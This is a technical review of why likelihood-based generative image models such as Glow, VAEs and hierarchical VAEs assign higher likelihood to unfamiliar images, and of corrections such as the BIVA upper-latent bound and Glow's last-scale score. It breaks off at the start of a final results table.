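# Detecting unfamiliar images with the higher levels of hierarchical VAEs and multi-scale flows

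## Why image models find some unfamiliar images more likely than familiar ones

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning system's training data. Inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution. Detection is needed because a classifier assigns every input to one of its known classes, often with high confidence. For example, it may confidently label a rotated handwritten digit as a different digit. The stakes are higher for classifiers that identify bacteria from genomic sequences. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) studies such classifiers and cites estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of these sequences belong to bacteria still unknown. An OOD detector placed before the classifier would let the system decline to classify them.

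A generative model seems naturally suited to detecting OOD images. It defines a probability density p(x) over images, and its developers fit it by maximum likelihood, adjusting its parameters to make the density of the training images as high as possible. Because the density must integrate to one over all images, raising it for the training images lowers it elsewhere, so images unlike the training images should have low density. A threshold on log p(x) could then identify OOD images without class labels or OOD examples. Christopher Bishop proposed this method in 1994, and a workshop panel was still recommending it in December 2017.

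### The failure in Glow

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried the idea on pairs of standard image datasets. Their main model was a small version of Glow, which belongs to the flows: invertible networks that map an image x to a latent code z = f(x) of the same size. A simple density p_z, usually a standard Gaussian, covers the codes, and the change-of-variables formula gives the exact log-likelihood of the image:

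log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The second term, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. Glow builds f from coupling layers, which make the determinant easy to compute. Each layer copies half of its input unchanged and uses that half to compute a scale and a shift for the other half, so the layer's log-determinant is a sum of log scales. Glow is also a multi-scale flow, which means it outputs part of the code at each of several resolutions and passes the rest on to the next.

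Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs of ten kinds of object, and then evaluated it on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs of the same size. They reported bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of pixel values, so lower means more likely. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and SVHN images 2.389. The model therefore gave SVHN images a higher likelihood on average, by 1.075 bits for each of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, or about 3,300 bits per image. A second Glow, trained on the greyscale clothing pictures of FashionMNIST, averaged 2.958 on FashionMNIST test images and 1.833 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, a difference of about 880 bits per image over 784 pixels.

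The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods lies to the right of the CIFAR-10 histogram, so these averages are not the result of a few odd images. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows barely changed the result. SVHN had lower bits per dimension than CIFAR-10 throughout training, so early stopping would not have helped. The same inversion occurred in a Glow trained on the celebrity faces of CelebA and tested on SVHN, and in two other kinds of model, a VAE and PixelCNN (an autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel value from the ones before it). However, a Glow trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN. The CIFAR-10 model assigned its highest likelihood to images of a single constant colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

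In Glow, SVHN codes had slightly lower density than CIFAR-10 codes, but the volume term more than made up for it, giving SVHN the higher likelihood. The volume term alone does not explain the result, because SVHN still had the higher likelihood when Nalisnick and colleagues rebuilt Glow so that the term was the same for every input. For this constant-volume version, they approximated the likelihood gap with a second-order expansion around the mean image, and the sign of the result depends only on pixel variances. Summed over the image, the variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, while the means nearly coincide. SVHN therefore lies inside CIFAR-10, closer to the centre, where the density is higher. The expansion is crude and covers only constant-volume flows, but it correctly predicts that greying images, which shrinks their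 variance, raises their likelihood.

### Measuring a detector by AUROC

Researchers usually measure how often a detector is right about individual images with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because averages over datasets don't show this. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD image as more unusual than a random in-distribution image. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100 per cent, and one that guesses at random has 50 per cent.

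A value below 50 means that the score distinguishes the two datasets but ranks them in the wrong order. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) measured 8.8 for the likelihood of a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, so the SVHN image received the higher likelihood in about 91 of 100 random pairs. Reversing the score would raise this result to 91.2, but it would lower the result for a Glow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10 from 98.3 to 1.7. It would also cause random noise to be accepted as familiar. Neither direction works in every case, because whether the ranking is correct depends on which dataset is simpler.

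### Entropy as an explanation

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the inversion with an identity that takes one line to derive. Let q be the distribution of the test images and p the model. The KL divergence KL(q‖p) is the average of log q(x) − log p(x) over images from q; it measures how far q is from the model and is zero when the two are equal. The entropy H(q) is the average of −log q(x), a measure of how varied the images of q are, whatever the model. Add the two, and log q(x) drops out:

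E_q[log p(x)] = −KL(q‖p) − H(q)

Only the KL divergence reflects unfamiliarity, but the average log-likelihood also depends on the entropy of the test images. If the test images are much less varied than the training images, their lower entropy can outweigh a large divergence.

Even a perfect model can assign a higher probability to unfamiliar data than to familiar data. Suppose a model exactly describes a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. A typical record of 1,000 tosses has a log-probability of about −971 bits. A two-headed coin produces 1,000 heads, which the model gives a log-probability of 1,000 × log2 0.6, or about −737 bits. That is 234 bits higher, although the first coin would practically never produce this record. The two-headed coin has a divergence from the model of 737 bits and no entropy, while the first coin has no divergence and 971 bits of entropy.

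Even when OOD images have a higher log-likelihood on average than in-distribution images, this may not hold for most single images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to show when it does. If μ is the average log-likelihood advantage of the OOD images and σ² is the sum of the two datasets' log-likelihood variances, then a random OOD image has a higher likelihood than a random in-distribution one with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². If μ is five times σ, this probability is at least 96 per cent.

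The evidence that entropy drives the failure on images comes from proxies, because nobody can compute the entropy of CIFAR-10 directly and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiment to separate the two terms. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) used the length of a losslessly compressed image file. Across a dozen datasets, the likelihoods from models trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation below −0.9 with compressed length. They also averaged the pixels of pure noise images over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour, and the likelihood rose at each step.

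*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) instead made the simple images more complex. Kim and Yoon added slight Gaussian noise to SVHN images only and scored them with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. As the noise increased, AUROC rose from its usual low value to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of around 0.01. This fits the entropy account well, though noise presumably also takes the images further from the training set, so the divergence may have grown too. A variant that replaced each image entirely with noise is harder to explain away. The less the original image resembled the training images, according to a separate pretrained network, the stronger the noise that replaced it. The flow's likelihood separated the datasets about as well as it did when noise was added to the images, even though any information about their content now came from the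 pretrained network.

Entropy alone cannot explain why models trained on CIFAR-10 assign high likelihood to SVHN images. If the model were perfect and no SVHN image could occur in CIFAR-10, KL(q‖p) would be infinite and the likelihood of SVHN would collapse. It does not, so imperfect fit must also contribute, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede. Flows in particular fit the local smoothness that photographs of all kinds share, and those low-level statistics dominate their likelihood.

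A detector can flag images whose likelihoods are too high as well as those whose likelihoods are too low. Nalisnick and others proposed such a typicality test in 2019. It needs a batch of images from one source to work well, and it cannot detect unfamiliar images whose likelihoods fall in the normal range.

### The same failure in variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates an image in two steps. It draws a latent vector z from a simple prior p(z), then draws the image from a decoder p(x|z). The likelihood p(x) is the integral of p(x|z)p(z) over every possible z, which is intractable in high dimensions. A second network, the encoder, gets round this. It outputs an approximate posterior q(z|x), a distribution over the latents that could have produced x, and Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe it as an approximate inverse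 of the generative model. Training maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, written L:

L(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)) ≤ log p(x)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the image from its latents, and the second penalizes latents that depart from the prior. L is lower than log p(x) by exactly KL(q(z|x)‖p(z|x)), the divergence of the approximate posterior from the true one, so a poor encoder loosens the bound. To get a closer estimate, researchers average over several samples from the encoder, which gives the importance-weighted bound.

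Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, trained a VAE, a Glow and a PixelCNN on CIFAR-10 and compared their average bits per dimension:

| Test images | VAE | Glow | PixelCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.12 | 4.05 | 3.57 |
| SVHN | 3.63 | 2.65 | 2.39 |
| Constant colour | 2.49 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Noise | 5.98 | 9.38 | 10.17 |

All three models assign higher likelihoods to SVHN than to the familiar images, but the gap is 0.49 bits for the VAE and 1.40 for Glow. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the VAE's gap is smaller because its narrow latent vector forces it to ignore some of the detail that the other models have to account for pixel by pixel. The smaller gap doesn't help detection, because the datasets' likelihoods overlap more and corrections that rely on a wide gap are less effective. The VAE also reconstructed SVHN's house numbers surprisingly well, so reconstruction error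 can't replace likelihood as a way to detect them.

A hierarchical VAE replaces the single latent vector with a stack z1 to zL, in which z1 is closest to the pixels and zL is the top. With three levels, the model generates from the top down:

p(x, z1, z2, z3) = p(z3) p(z2|z3) p(z1|z2) p(x|z1)

The factors p(z2|z3) and p(z1|z2) are conditional priors, the model's own distributions over lower latents given the higher ones. Inference, the passage from an image to its latents, can run in either direction. Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, write the two orders in this form:

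bottom-up: q(z1|x) q(z2|z1) q(z3|z2)

top-down: q(z3|x) q(z2|z3) q(z1|z2)

In the bottom-up order, the encoder infers each level only from the level below, so z3 depends only on what z2 has kept of the image. In the top-down order, it infers z3 first and then the lower levels, the same order in which the model generates. Implementations usually also feed features of x into every step of the top-down pass, which the formula omits. Both kinds train on the ELBO, with a KL contribution from each level. The hierarchy is attractive for OOD detection because the upper latents tend to hold what an image shows and the lower ones its texture and edges. The plain ELBO makes little use of this, since the lower levels usually have far more dimensions and outweigh the upper ones in the sum.

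### Near and far tests

CIFAR-10 against SVHN became the standard demonstration, but it is an odd test for a detector of new objects. The house numbers in SVHN differ from the photographs in CIFAR-10 in smoothness, colour and layout as well as subject, and a detector may pick up any of these. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark suite for OOD detectors, defines near-OOD datasets as those that differ from the training data only in meaning, and far-OOD datasets as those that also differ visibly in domain. For a system trained on CIFAR-10, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) counts CIFAR-100 (small photographs of a hundred classes of object) and Tiny ImageNet as near, and digits, textures and scenes as far. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the same split.

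The labels "near" and "far" are a convention, and some of them change with the measure of distance. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) measures the distance between datasets with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. By that measure, CIFAR-100 is still near CIFAR-10 and textures are still far from it, but SVHN falls in a middle group. When the training set is Tiny ImageNet, SVHN becomes the far outlier.

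Near-distribution tests expose a different weakness of the likelihood. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Schirrmeister and colleagues measured an AUROC of 51.7 for the full likelihood of Glow, so the score barely separates the two datasets rather than ranking them in the wrong order. This is presumably because the datasets have similar entropy and the divergence between them is small compared with the spread of likelihoods within each. A correction that removes the influence of entropy can fix the SVHN result and still leave this one near chance.

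### Rival corrections

Several corrections divide the likelihood by that of a second, more general model r. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's identity shows why this helps. Apply it to both models and subtract, and H(q) cancels:

E_q[log p(x) − log r(x)] = KL(q‖r) − KL(q‖p)

The difference is low for unfamiliar images as long as they are far from p and not much further from r than the training images are. Whether this holds depends on the choice of r.

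Ren and colleagues train their background model, r, on copies of the training images with random noise in place of some pixel values, typically 10 to 20 per cent. The noise destroys the objects but leaves the general statistics of the background, so the ratio should keep only the part of the likelihood that depends on objects. With PixelCNN++, the ratio raised AUROC from 9.5 to 93.1 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 8.9 to 99.4 on FashionMNIST against MNIST. Ren and colleagues tuned the noise on different datasets from the ones they tested on, but Havtorn and colleagues still object that designing the noise requires some knowledge of how the OOD images will differ.

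Serrà and colleagues replace the second network with an ordinary image compressor. Their input-complexity score is the negative log-likelihood in bits per dimension minus the compressed length of the image in the same units, and a high score marks an image as OOD. On a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the score raised AUROC from 8.3 to 95.0 for SVHN and from 58.2 to 73.6 for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gain is hard to interpret because the comparison set was Glow's training images. Against that set, even CIFAR-10 test images get an AUROC of 61.8, when they should get 50. Schirrmeister and colleagues repeated the method with held-out images and the PNG compressor, and got 75.4 on SVHN and 57.3 on CIFAR-100. Some of the drop may be due to the compressor, since the higher figures came from FLIF, which compresses better than PNG.

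Xiao and colleagues designed a correction for VAEs, called likelihood regret, after finding both of these ratios much less effective on them. The method holds the decoder fixed, re-optimises the encoder for a single image, and uses the resulting gain in the ELBO as the score. The gain should be small for an image like the training data, on which the encoder already does well, and large for an unfamiliar one. AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 16.1 to 87.6. The method needs a separate optimisation run for every image, which Havtorn and colleagues consider computationally demanding for large hierarchical VAEs.

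## BIVA and the bound that infers only the upper latents

In *BIVA*, Maaløe, Fraccaro and colleagues (2019) introduced a way to score images by the upper levels of a hierarchical VAE. They mainly aimed to show that VAEs with many levels could compete with flows and autoregressive models on likelihood, but deep hierarchies tend to leave their upper levels unused. When they trained a 15-level Ladder VAE, an earlier model with top-down inference, on CIFAR-10, only the lowest seven levels carried any information about the image. The rest had undergone posterior collapse, meaning that they followed their prior whatever the image was.

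BIVA, short for Bidirectional-Inference Variational Autoencoder, changes the Ladder VAE in two ways. The generative model gains a deterministic path from top to bottom, so each latent depends on all the latents above it, not just the next one up. The encoder works in both directions. Every latent below the top has two parts. The encoder infers one on the way up from the image and the other on the way back down, when it can also use the higher latents. Because the upward pass draws random samples, the components of the top latent can be correlated given the image, which Maaløe and colleagues consider fundamental for extracting good high-level features.

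On CIFAR-10, the Ladder VAE reached 3.60 bits per dimension. Adding the deterministic path lowered this to 3.41 and kept all 15 levels active. The full BIVA reached 3.12. A 29-level model with the deterministic path but no upward sampling reached only 3.45, so depth alone does not explain BIVA's advantage. BIVA did better than Glow (3.35) but worse than PixelCNN++ (2.92).

The better likelihood did not fix the inversion. BIVA averaged 2.28 bits per dimension on SVHN, so it too assigned a higher likelihood to house numbers than to the photographs it was trained on.

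### Why the top level barely affects the ELBO

For a three-level VAE with bottom-up inference, the KL part of the ELBO is a sum with one term per level:

E_q[ log q(z1|x)/p(z1|z2) + log q(z2|z1)/p(z2|z3) + log q(z3|z2)/p(z3) ]

Each distribution here is a Gaussian with independent components, so each log-ratio is itself a sum over the dimensions of one latent. A latent with more dimensions therefore tends to contribute more. In the CIFAR-10 model that Havtorn and colleagues built, z1 has 16 × 16 × 128 = 32,768 dimensions, z2 has 8 × 8 × 64 = 4,096 and z3 has 32. The top level holds about 0.09 per cent of the total. (These sizes come from the paper's appendix, which lists three levels, although the main text gives four.)

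The number of dimensions is only a rough guide, since a dimension that follows its prior contributes nothing, but the imbalance is so large that this hardly matters. SVHN images have an advantage of 1.12 bits per dimension under this model, or about 3,400 bits per image. To cancel that, each of the 32 top dimensions would have to lower the bound by about 108 bits more, on average, for SVHN images than for CIFAR-10 images.

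Havtorn and colleagues also make an argument about the exact likelihood, which does not involve an encoder. Suppose the decoder is deterministic, so the top latent z fixes the image: x = f(z), where f is a chain of layers f1 to fL that get wider towards the pixels. A change of variables, as in a flow, then gives

log p(x) = log p(z) − ½ Σ log det(JᵢᵀJᵢ)

where Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives of layer fᵢ. The determinant of a d × d matrix typically scales like λ^d for some number λ, so its logarithm grows in proportion to d. The widest layers are those nearest the pixels, and their terms should dominate the sum. If the entries of Jᵢ are independent Gaussians, the factor that a layer is expected to contribute to the likelihood shrinks faster than exponentially as the layer widens.

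Havtorn and colleagues acknowledge that the deterministic decoder is a limiting assumption, since a real hierarchical VAE adds fresh randomness at every level. The formula also has a problem because, in general, the determinant splits into one factor per layer only if all the latent layers are equally wide, and here they are not. A deterministic decoder that starts from 32 numbers can only reach a 32-dimensional surface in the space of images. Each layer stretches that surface in 32 directions, however wide the layer is, so width alone does not make the lowest layers dominant. The argument from the ELBO avoids this problem because every level has random dimensions of its own, and it is the better reason to expect the top level to have little influence.

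### Deriving the bound

Maaløe and colleagues proposed a different lower bound, L>k, which infers only the latents above level k from the image. It draws the lowest k latents from the model's conditional prior. The derivation is easiest to follow with two levels and k = 1. The log-likelihood is

log p(x) = log ∫∫ p(x|z1) p(z1|z2) p(z2) dz1 dz2

Multiply and divide by q(z2|x), the encoder's distribution over the upper latent:

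log p(x) = log ∫∫ q(z2|x) p(z1|z2) · [ p(x|z1) p(z2) / q(z2|x) ] dz1 dz2

The two factors in front of the bracket form a probability distribution over z1 and z2. The integral is therefore the average value of the bracket when z2 comes from the encoder and z1 comes from the conditional prior. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs:

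log p(x) ≥ E[ log p(x|z1) + log p(z2) − log q(z2|x) ] = L>1

The same steps give the ordinary ELBO if the encoder infers both latents. The encoder can then fit z1 to the image, and the bound includes a penalty for how far the encoder's distribution for z1 departs from p(z1|z2). L>1 has no such penalty because it samples z1 from p(z1|z2). But z1 then contains only the information about the image that is in z2, so the reconstruction term log p(x|z1) is usually much lower.

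In a bottom-up model, the encoder infers z2 from z1 rather than from x, so it doesn't give q(z2|x) directly. Havtorn and colleagues obtain this distribution by passing the mean of q(z1|x) upwards instead of a random sample. The bound is still valid because it holds for any q(z2|x) that covers the possible values of z2, and a poor choice only makes it looser.

With any number of levels, the bound is

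L>k = E[ log p(x|z) + log p(z>k) − log q(z>k|x) ]

where z>k, the latents above level k, come from q(z>k|x) and the lowest k latents come from p(z≤k|z>k). At k = 0 this is the ordinary ELBO. At k = L the image has no influence on any latent, and the bound is just the average of log p(x|z) over images that the model makes up from nothing. Havtorn and colleagues always found L>k to be no higher than the ELBO in practice, though no theorem guarantees it. The bound also depends on upper latents that hold information about the image, and Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with An Adaptive Likelihood Ratio on Informative Hierarchical VAE*, report that posterior collapse seriously limits OOD detection for this reason.

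### What the upper latents keep

Decoding the latents that L>k uses shows what the upper levels retain. Havtorn and colleagues did this with a BIVA trained on CelebA faces. In one example, as the conditional prior supplies more of the lower-level latents, a person's sunglasses first turn into ordinary glasses and then disappear. In another, a man with long hair turns into a long-haired woman. Both changes are towards what is more common in the training set, where ordinary glasses outnumber sunglasses and most faces have neither.

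The change is larger for unfamiliar images. A hierarchical VAE trained on FashionMNIST's clothing images reconstructs MNIST digits surprisingly well when it infers all its latents. When it infers only the upper ones, the reconstructed digits look increasingly like clothing. Reconstructions of clothing images also lose some detail, but they still look like clothing.

Havtorn and colleagues suggest that this happens because the lower levels learn features general enough to describe almost any image. To test the idea, they trained one hierarchical VAE on FashionMNIST and another on MNIST, gave both the same images and found that their internal features correlated strongly in the early layers and less in the later ones. The models had therefore learned much the same low-level features from quite different images, which is consistent with good reconstructions of unfamiliar images from the lower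 latents.

An invented example shows how this affects the score. Suppose the upper latent records only that an image shows a face, and z1 records the eyewear: none in 90 per cent of faces, glasses in 8 per cent and sunglasses in 2 per cent. The decoder gives an image a log-probability of −100 bits if z1 has the right eyewear and −400 bits if not. When the encoder infers z1 correctly, the ELBO is about −100 bits for a bare face and −106 bits for a face with sunglasses, leaving out the upper latent's term, which is the same for both. L>1 averages over eyewear drawn from the prior, so it gives the bare face 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × (−400) = −130 bits and the face with sunglasses 0.02 × (−100) + 0.98 × (−400) = −394 bits. The two faces therefore differ by 264 bits under L>1, compared with about 6 bits under the ELBO.

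So L>k heavily penalises any detail that the upper latents do not predict. This is useful when the upper latents predict a shirt and the image shows a digit. But it also penalises familiar images with unusual details, such as sunglasses, which do occur in the training data.

### The first test

Maaløe and colleagues tried the bound on the 15-level BIVA trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the average bits per dimension:

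| Bound | Levels inferred from the image | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| L>0 (ELBO) | 15 | 3.12 | 2.28 |
| L>9 | 6 | 20.93 | 26.76 |
| L>11 | 4 | 35.34 | 58.82 |
| L>13 | 2 | 79.36 | 121.04 |

Once the model infers only the top six levels, the averages are in the right order, and the gap widens as k increases. However, these values no longer make sense as likelihoods, because storing an uncompressed pixel value takes 8 bits and even the familiar images score far worse than that. At high k, L>k measures how poorly a typical guess from the upper latents matches the actual image.

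The FashionMNIST result is less informative because there was no inversion to correct. A six-level BIVA already gave MNIST a lower ELBO than FashionMNIST, with average negative log-likelihoods of 128.60 and 94.05 respectively. Havtorn and colleagues found the opposite order with their own model. Its lowest latent has 14 × 14 × 8 = 1,568 dimensions, while BIVA's lowest level in this experiment was a dense layer of width 48, which may have been too narrow to copy an arbitrary digit. The two groups also converted the grey pixels to black and white differently, and neither tested which difference matters.

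Maaløe and colleagues reported averages and histograms but no AUROC.

### The bound as a detector

Havtorn and colleagues measured the bound's AUROC on simpler hierarchical VAEs with bottom-up inference:

| Test | Bound | In-distribution, bits per dimension | OOD, bits per dimension | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | L>0 | 3.74 | 2.62 | 8.3 |
| | L>1 | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| | L>2 | 54.3 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
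| FashionMNIST against MNIST | L>0 | 0.420 | 0.317 | 26.8 |
| | L>1 | 0.476 | 0.601 | 59.3 |
| | L>2 | 0.579 | 0.881 | 71.2 |

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, no longer inferring z1 from the image barely improves detection, even though z1 holds nearly nine tenths of the latent dimensions. The gap between the two datasets' averages even grows in the wrong direction. The 4,096 dimensions of z2 presumably still carry much local detail, and smooth images remain easier to approximate than busy ones. The order of the averages reverses at k = 2, where only the small top latent is inferred from the image.

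Even then, AUROC is only 69.3, so the bound misranks about three in ten pairs. Scores within each dataset vary so much that the two distributions overlap heavily, even though their averages at k = 2 differ by 9.7 bits per dimension, or about 30,000 bits per image. A stronger model does not seem to remove the problem. Havtorn and colleagues saw the same overlap in their own ten-level BIVA, and they point out that it also seems to be present in the histograms Maaløe and colleagues published.

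Another result suggests that the k = 2 score is delicate. Havtorn and colleagues report an AUROC of 41.1 at k = 2 for CIFAR-10 against itself, where it should be 50. They apparently compared the training images with the test images. If so, the model scores images it has already seen somewhat better than new ones from the same source.

The bound helps on some other datasets and does harm on others. With the FashionMNIST model, using L>2 instead of the ELBO raised AUROC from 69.0 to 84.4 on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. On Omniglot, which contains characters from many alphabets, the ELBO scored 89.8, mainly because Omniglot images are mostly white. After Havtorn and colleagues inverted the grey scale to remove this clue, the ELBO scored 26.1 and L>2 scored 55.7, barely above chance.

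The bound made detection worse when the model was trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10. The ELBO reached 99.2, since there is no inversion in this direction, while L>1 scored 98.8 and L>2 only 74.6. Discarding the lower latents removes a bias when the unfamiliar images are simple but useful evidence when they are complex. No single k is best in both directions, and a user would not know in advance which kind of image to expect.

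### Why the datasets still overlap

Havtorn and colleagues trace the remaining overlap to the likelihood itself. Like the ELBO, L>k falls short of log p(x) by exactly the divergence of its latents from the true posterior:

L>k = log p(x) − KL( p(z≤k|z>k) q(z>k|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

This divergence should be large for an image whose details the upper latents cannot predict. But the bound also contains log p(x), which is still higher for simple images.

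The averages in the table show roughly how much this matters. Subtracting the bits for L>0, which here closely approximates −log p(x), from those for L>2 estimates the divergence. On the FashionMNIST model, the divergence is 0.159 bits per dimension for clothing and 0.564 for digits, a difference of 0.405 in the right direction. The likelihood offsets 0.103 of this, about a quarter. On the CIFAR-10 model, the divergence is 50.6 for CIFAR-10 and 61.4 for SVHN, and the likelihood offsets only 1.1 of the 10.8 difference.

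The explanation therefore fits the greyscale test better than the colour one. The likelihood-ratio score LLR>k subtracts L>k from the ELBO to cancel log p(x), but on CIFAR-10 most of the overlap probably comes from the divergence. The divergence varies widely between photographs because a 32-number summary leaves out far more of a cluttered scene than of a plain one.

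## The last scale of a Glow flow as a score

The bound L>k still scores every pixel, so unusual detail lowers it even when the upper latents are ordinary. The log-likelihood of a multi-scale flow is an exact sum with one contribution per scale, so a score can leave out fine detail. Schirrmeister and colleagues proposed scoring images by the contribution of Glow's last and coarsest scale alone.

### How Glow splits an image

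A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values. Glow first rearranges each 2 × 2 block of pixels into one position with four times as many channels, which gives a 16 × 16 grid with 12 channels. It then transforms the grid with a series of invertible layers and outputs half of the channels as the latent code z1. It passes the other half, h1, to the next scale, where it repeats the procedure on an 8 × 8 grid and passes on h2. At the last scale, everything that remains becomes z3.

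| Scale | Grid and channels | Latent code | Numbers in the code | Numbers passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 16 × 16 × 12 | z1 | 1,536 | 1,536 |
| 8 × 8 | 8 × 8 × 24 | z2 | 768 | 768 |
| 4 × 4 | 4 × 4 × 48 | z3 | 768 | 0 |

The last scale therefore holds a quarter of the latent dimensions, whereas the top latent in Havtorn and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model held less than a thousandth.

Applying the change-of-variables formula to the first scale gives

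log p(x) = log p(z1) + log p(h1) + log |det ∂(z1, h1)/∂x|

The term log p(h1) expands in the same way at the next scale, and log p(h2) at the last one. The result is log p(x) = c1(x) + c2(x) + c3(x), with

c1(x) = log p(z1) + log |det ∂(z1, h1)/∂x|

c2(x) = log p(z2) + log |det ∂(z2, h2)/∂h1|

c3(x) = log p(z3) + log |det ∂z3/∂h2|

Each contribution is a latent density plus a log-determinant. This version treats the three codes as independent. Other implementations often make the density of an early code depend on what Glow passes to later scales, which changes c1 and c2 but not the formula for c3.

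The last-scale score is c3(x), and a low value marks an image as OOD. By the change-of-variables formula, c3(x) equals log p(h2), the log-density of the 768 numbers that reach the last scale. It is thus a likelihood in its own right, but of learned features instead of pixels. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's identity applies to it as well:

E_q[c3(x)] = −KL(q_h‖p_h) − H(q_h)

Here q_h is the distribution of h2 over the test images and p_h is the model's distribution for h2. Unfamiliar images can still score higher than familiar ones if their features vary much less. The last scale avoids this inversion only if the earlier scales have removed enough of the difference in entropy. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* hypothesizes that simple images gather in high-density regions of a flow's latent space, and the formula gives no reason to expect z3 to be an exception.

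The likelihood also does not determine how the total divides between the scales. Suppose an extra layer at the end of the 8 × 8 scale multiplies half of h2 by a factor that depends on the other half, and another layer at the start of the 4 × 4 scale undoes the multiplication. The codes z1, z2 and z3 and the likelihood of every image stay the same, so the maximum-likelihood objective is the same with or without the extra layers. But c2 gains the log-determinant of the first extra layer and c3 loses it. If the factor were 1 for photographs and e for house numbers, c3 would fall by 384 nats (about 554 bits) for the house numbers only. Whether c3 separates familiar from unfamiliar images therefore depends on the architecture and on how training goes, and only experiments can settle it.

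### What the whole likelihood measures

Schirrmeister and colleagues argue that the whole likelihood fails because natural images of all kinds share most of their low-level statistics, and convolutional networks are predisposed to learn these statistics whatever the dataset. They test this explanation in several experiments.

In one, they computed likelihoods from only the differences between nearby pixel values. These likelihoods ranked images much as Glow's did, with a Spearman correlation above 0.83. (Spearman's correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree completely.) They also compared Glow models trained on different datasets, whose likelihoods had correlations above 0.96. A model trained on house numbers thus ranks images by likelihood in nearly the same order as one trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. At the last scale, the mean correlation was only 0.26,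 against 0.99 for the whole likelihood, so the ranking at that scale depends much more on the training set.

Two of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers questioned these correlations. One pointed out that a high rank correlation shows that two quantities rise together, not that one makes up most of the other. This reviewer considered the question still unanswered after the authors' response, and also noted that Schirrmeister and colleagues had examined only one low-level feature, pixel differences. The other reviewer asked whether they had pooled the datasets before computing the correlations or averaged over separate datasets.

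Pooling datasets can produce a high Spearman correlation between two scores that are unrelated within each dataset, as long as both rank the datasets in the same order. For k datasets of equal size whose score ranges do not overlap, the pooled correlation is 1 − 1/k², which is 0.75 for two datasets and 0.89 for three. A pooled value of 0.83 could therefore come almost entirely from SVHN being smoother than CIFAR-10 as a group. The correlation of 0.96 between Glow models is harder to explain this way, since it would take five completely separated datasets.

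An experiment with Fourier transforms avoids the problem by changing the images themselves. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests lie. Smoothness depends on amplitude, since a smooth image has weak high-frequency waves, while the outlines of objects depend mostly on phase. Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another and found that Glow's likelihood followed the image that supplied the amplitudes. Although such hybrids are unlike any natural photograph, this result shows better than a correlation could that the whole likelihood depends little on the objects.

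To test the role of the architecture, they replaced Glow's convolutional networks with fully connected ones, which have no built-in preference for local patterns. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, AUROC rose from 15 to 81. MNIST digits have the same entropy whichever model scores them, so the improvement must come from the divergence terms. Relative to clothing, the digits are further from the fully connected model than from the convolutional one. Kim and Yoon mention other work that reduced the failure in flows with coupling layers by changing which parts of the input each layer masks, which also suggests that the architecture contributes to the failure. Neither result shows that fully connected flows, whose number of weights grows quickly with image size, would be practical for colour photographs.

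### Exchanging the last code between images

A flow is invertible, so any set of codes decodes to an image. Schirrmeister and colleagues encoded two images, swapped their last codes, z3, and left z1 and z2 in place. When they ran the flow backwards, the object from each image appeared in the other. The last code therefore holds the main shapes, and the earlier ones mostly hold finer detail.

This is encouraging for a detector of new objects, but it describes what z3 contains, not how c3 depends on it. The score adds up the log-density over all 768 numbers. Two images may differ clearly in z3 and still have the same density, just as two points on opposite sides of a Gaussian's centre can. An unfamiliar object lowers the score only if it puts h2 where the model assigns low density.

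### Results on SVHN and LSUN

Schirrmeister and colleagues tested their Glow models of CIFAR-10 on SVHN and on LSUN, a set of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and churches. The table gives AUROC:

| Score | SVHN | LSUN |
|---|---|---|
| Whole likelihood | 8.8 | 69.3 |
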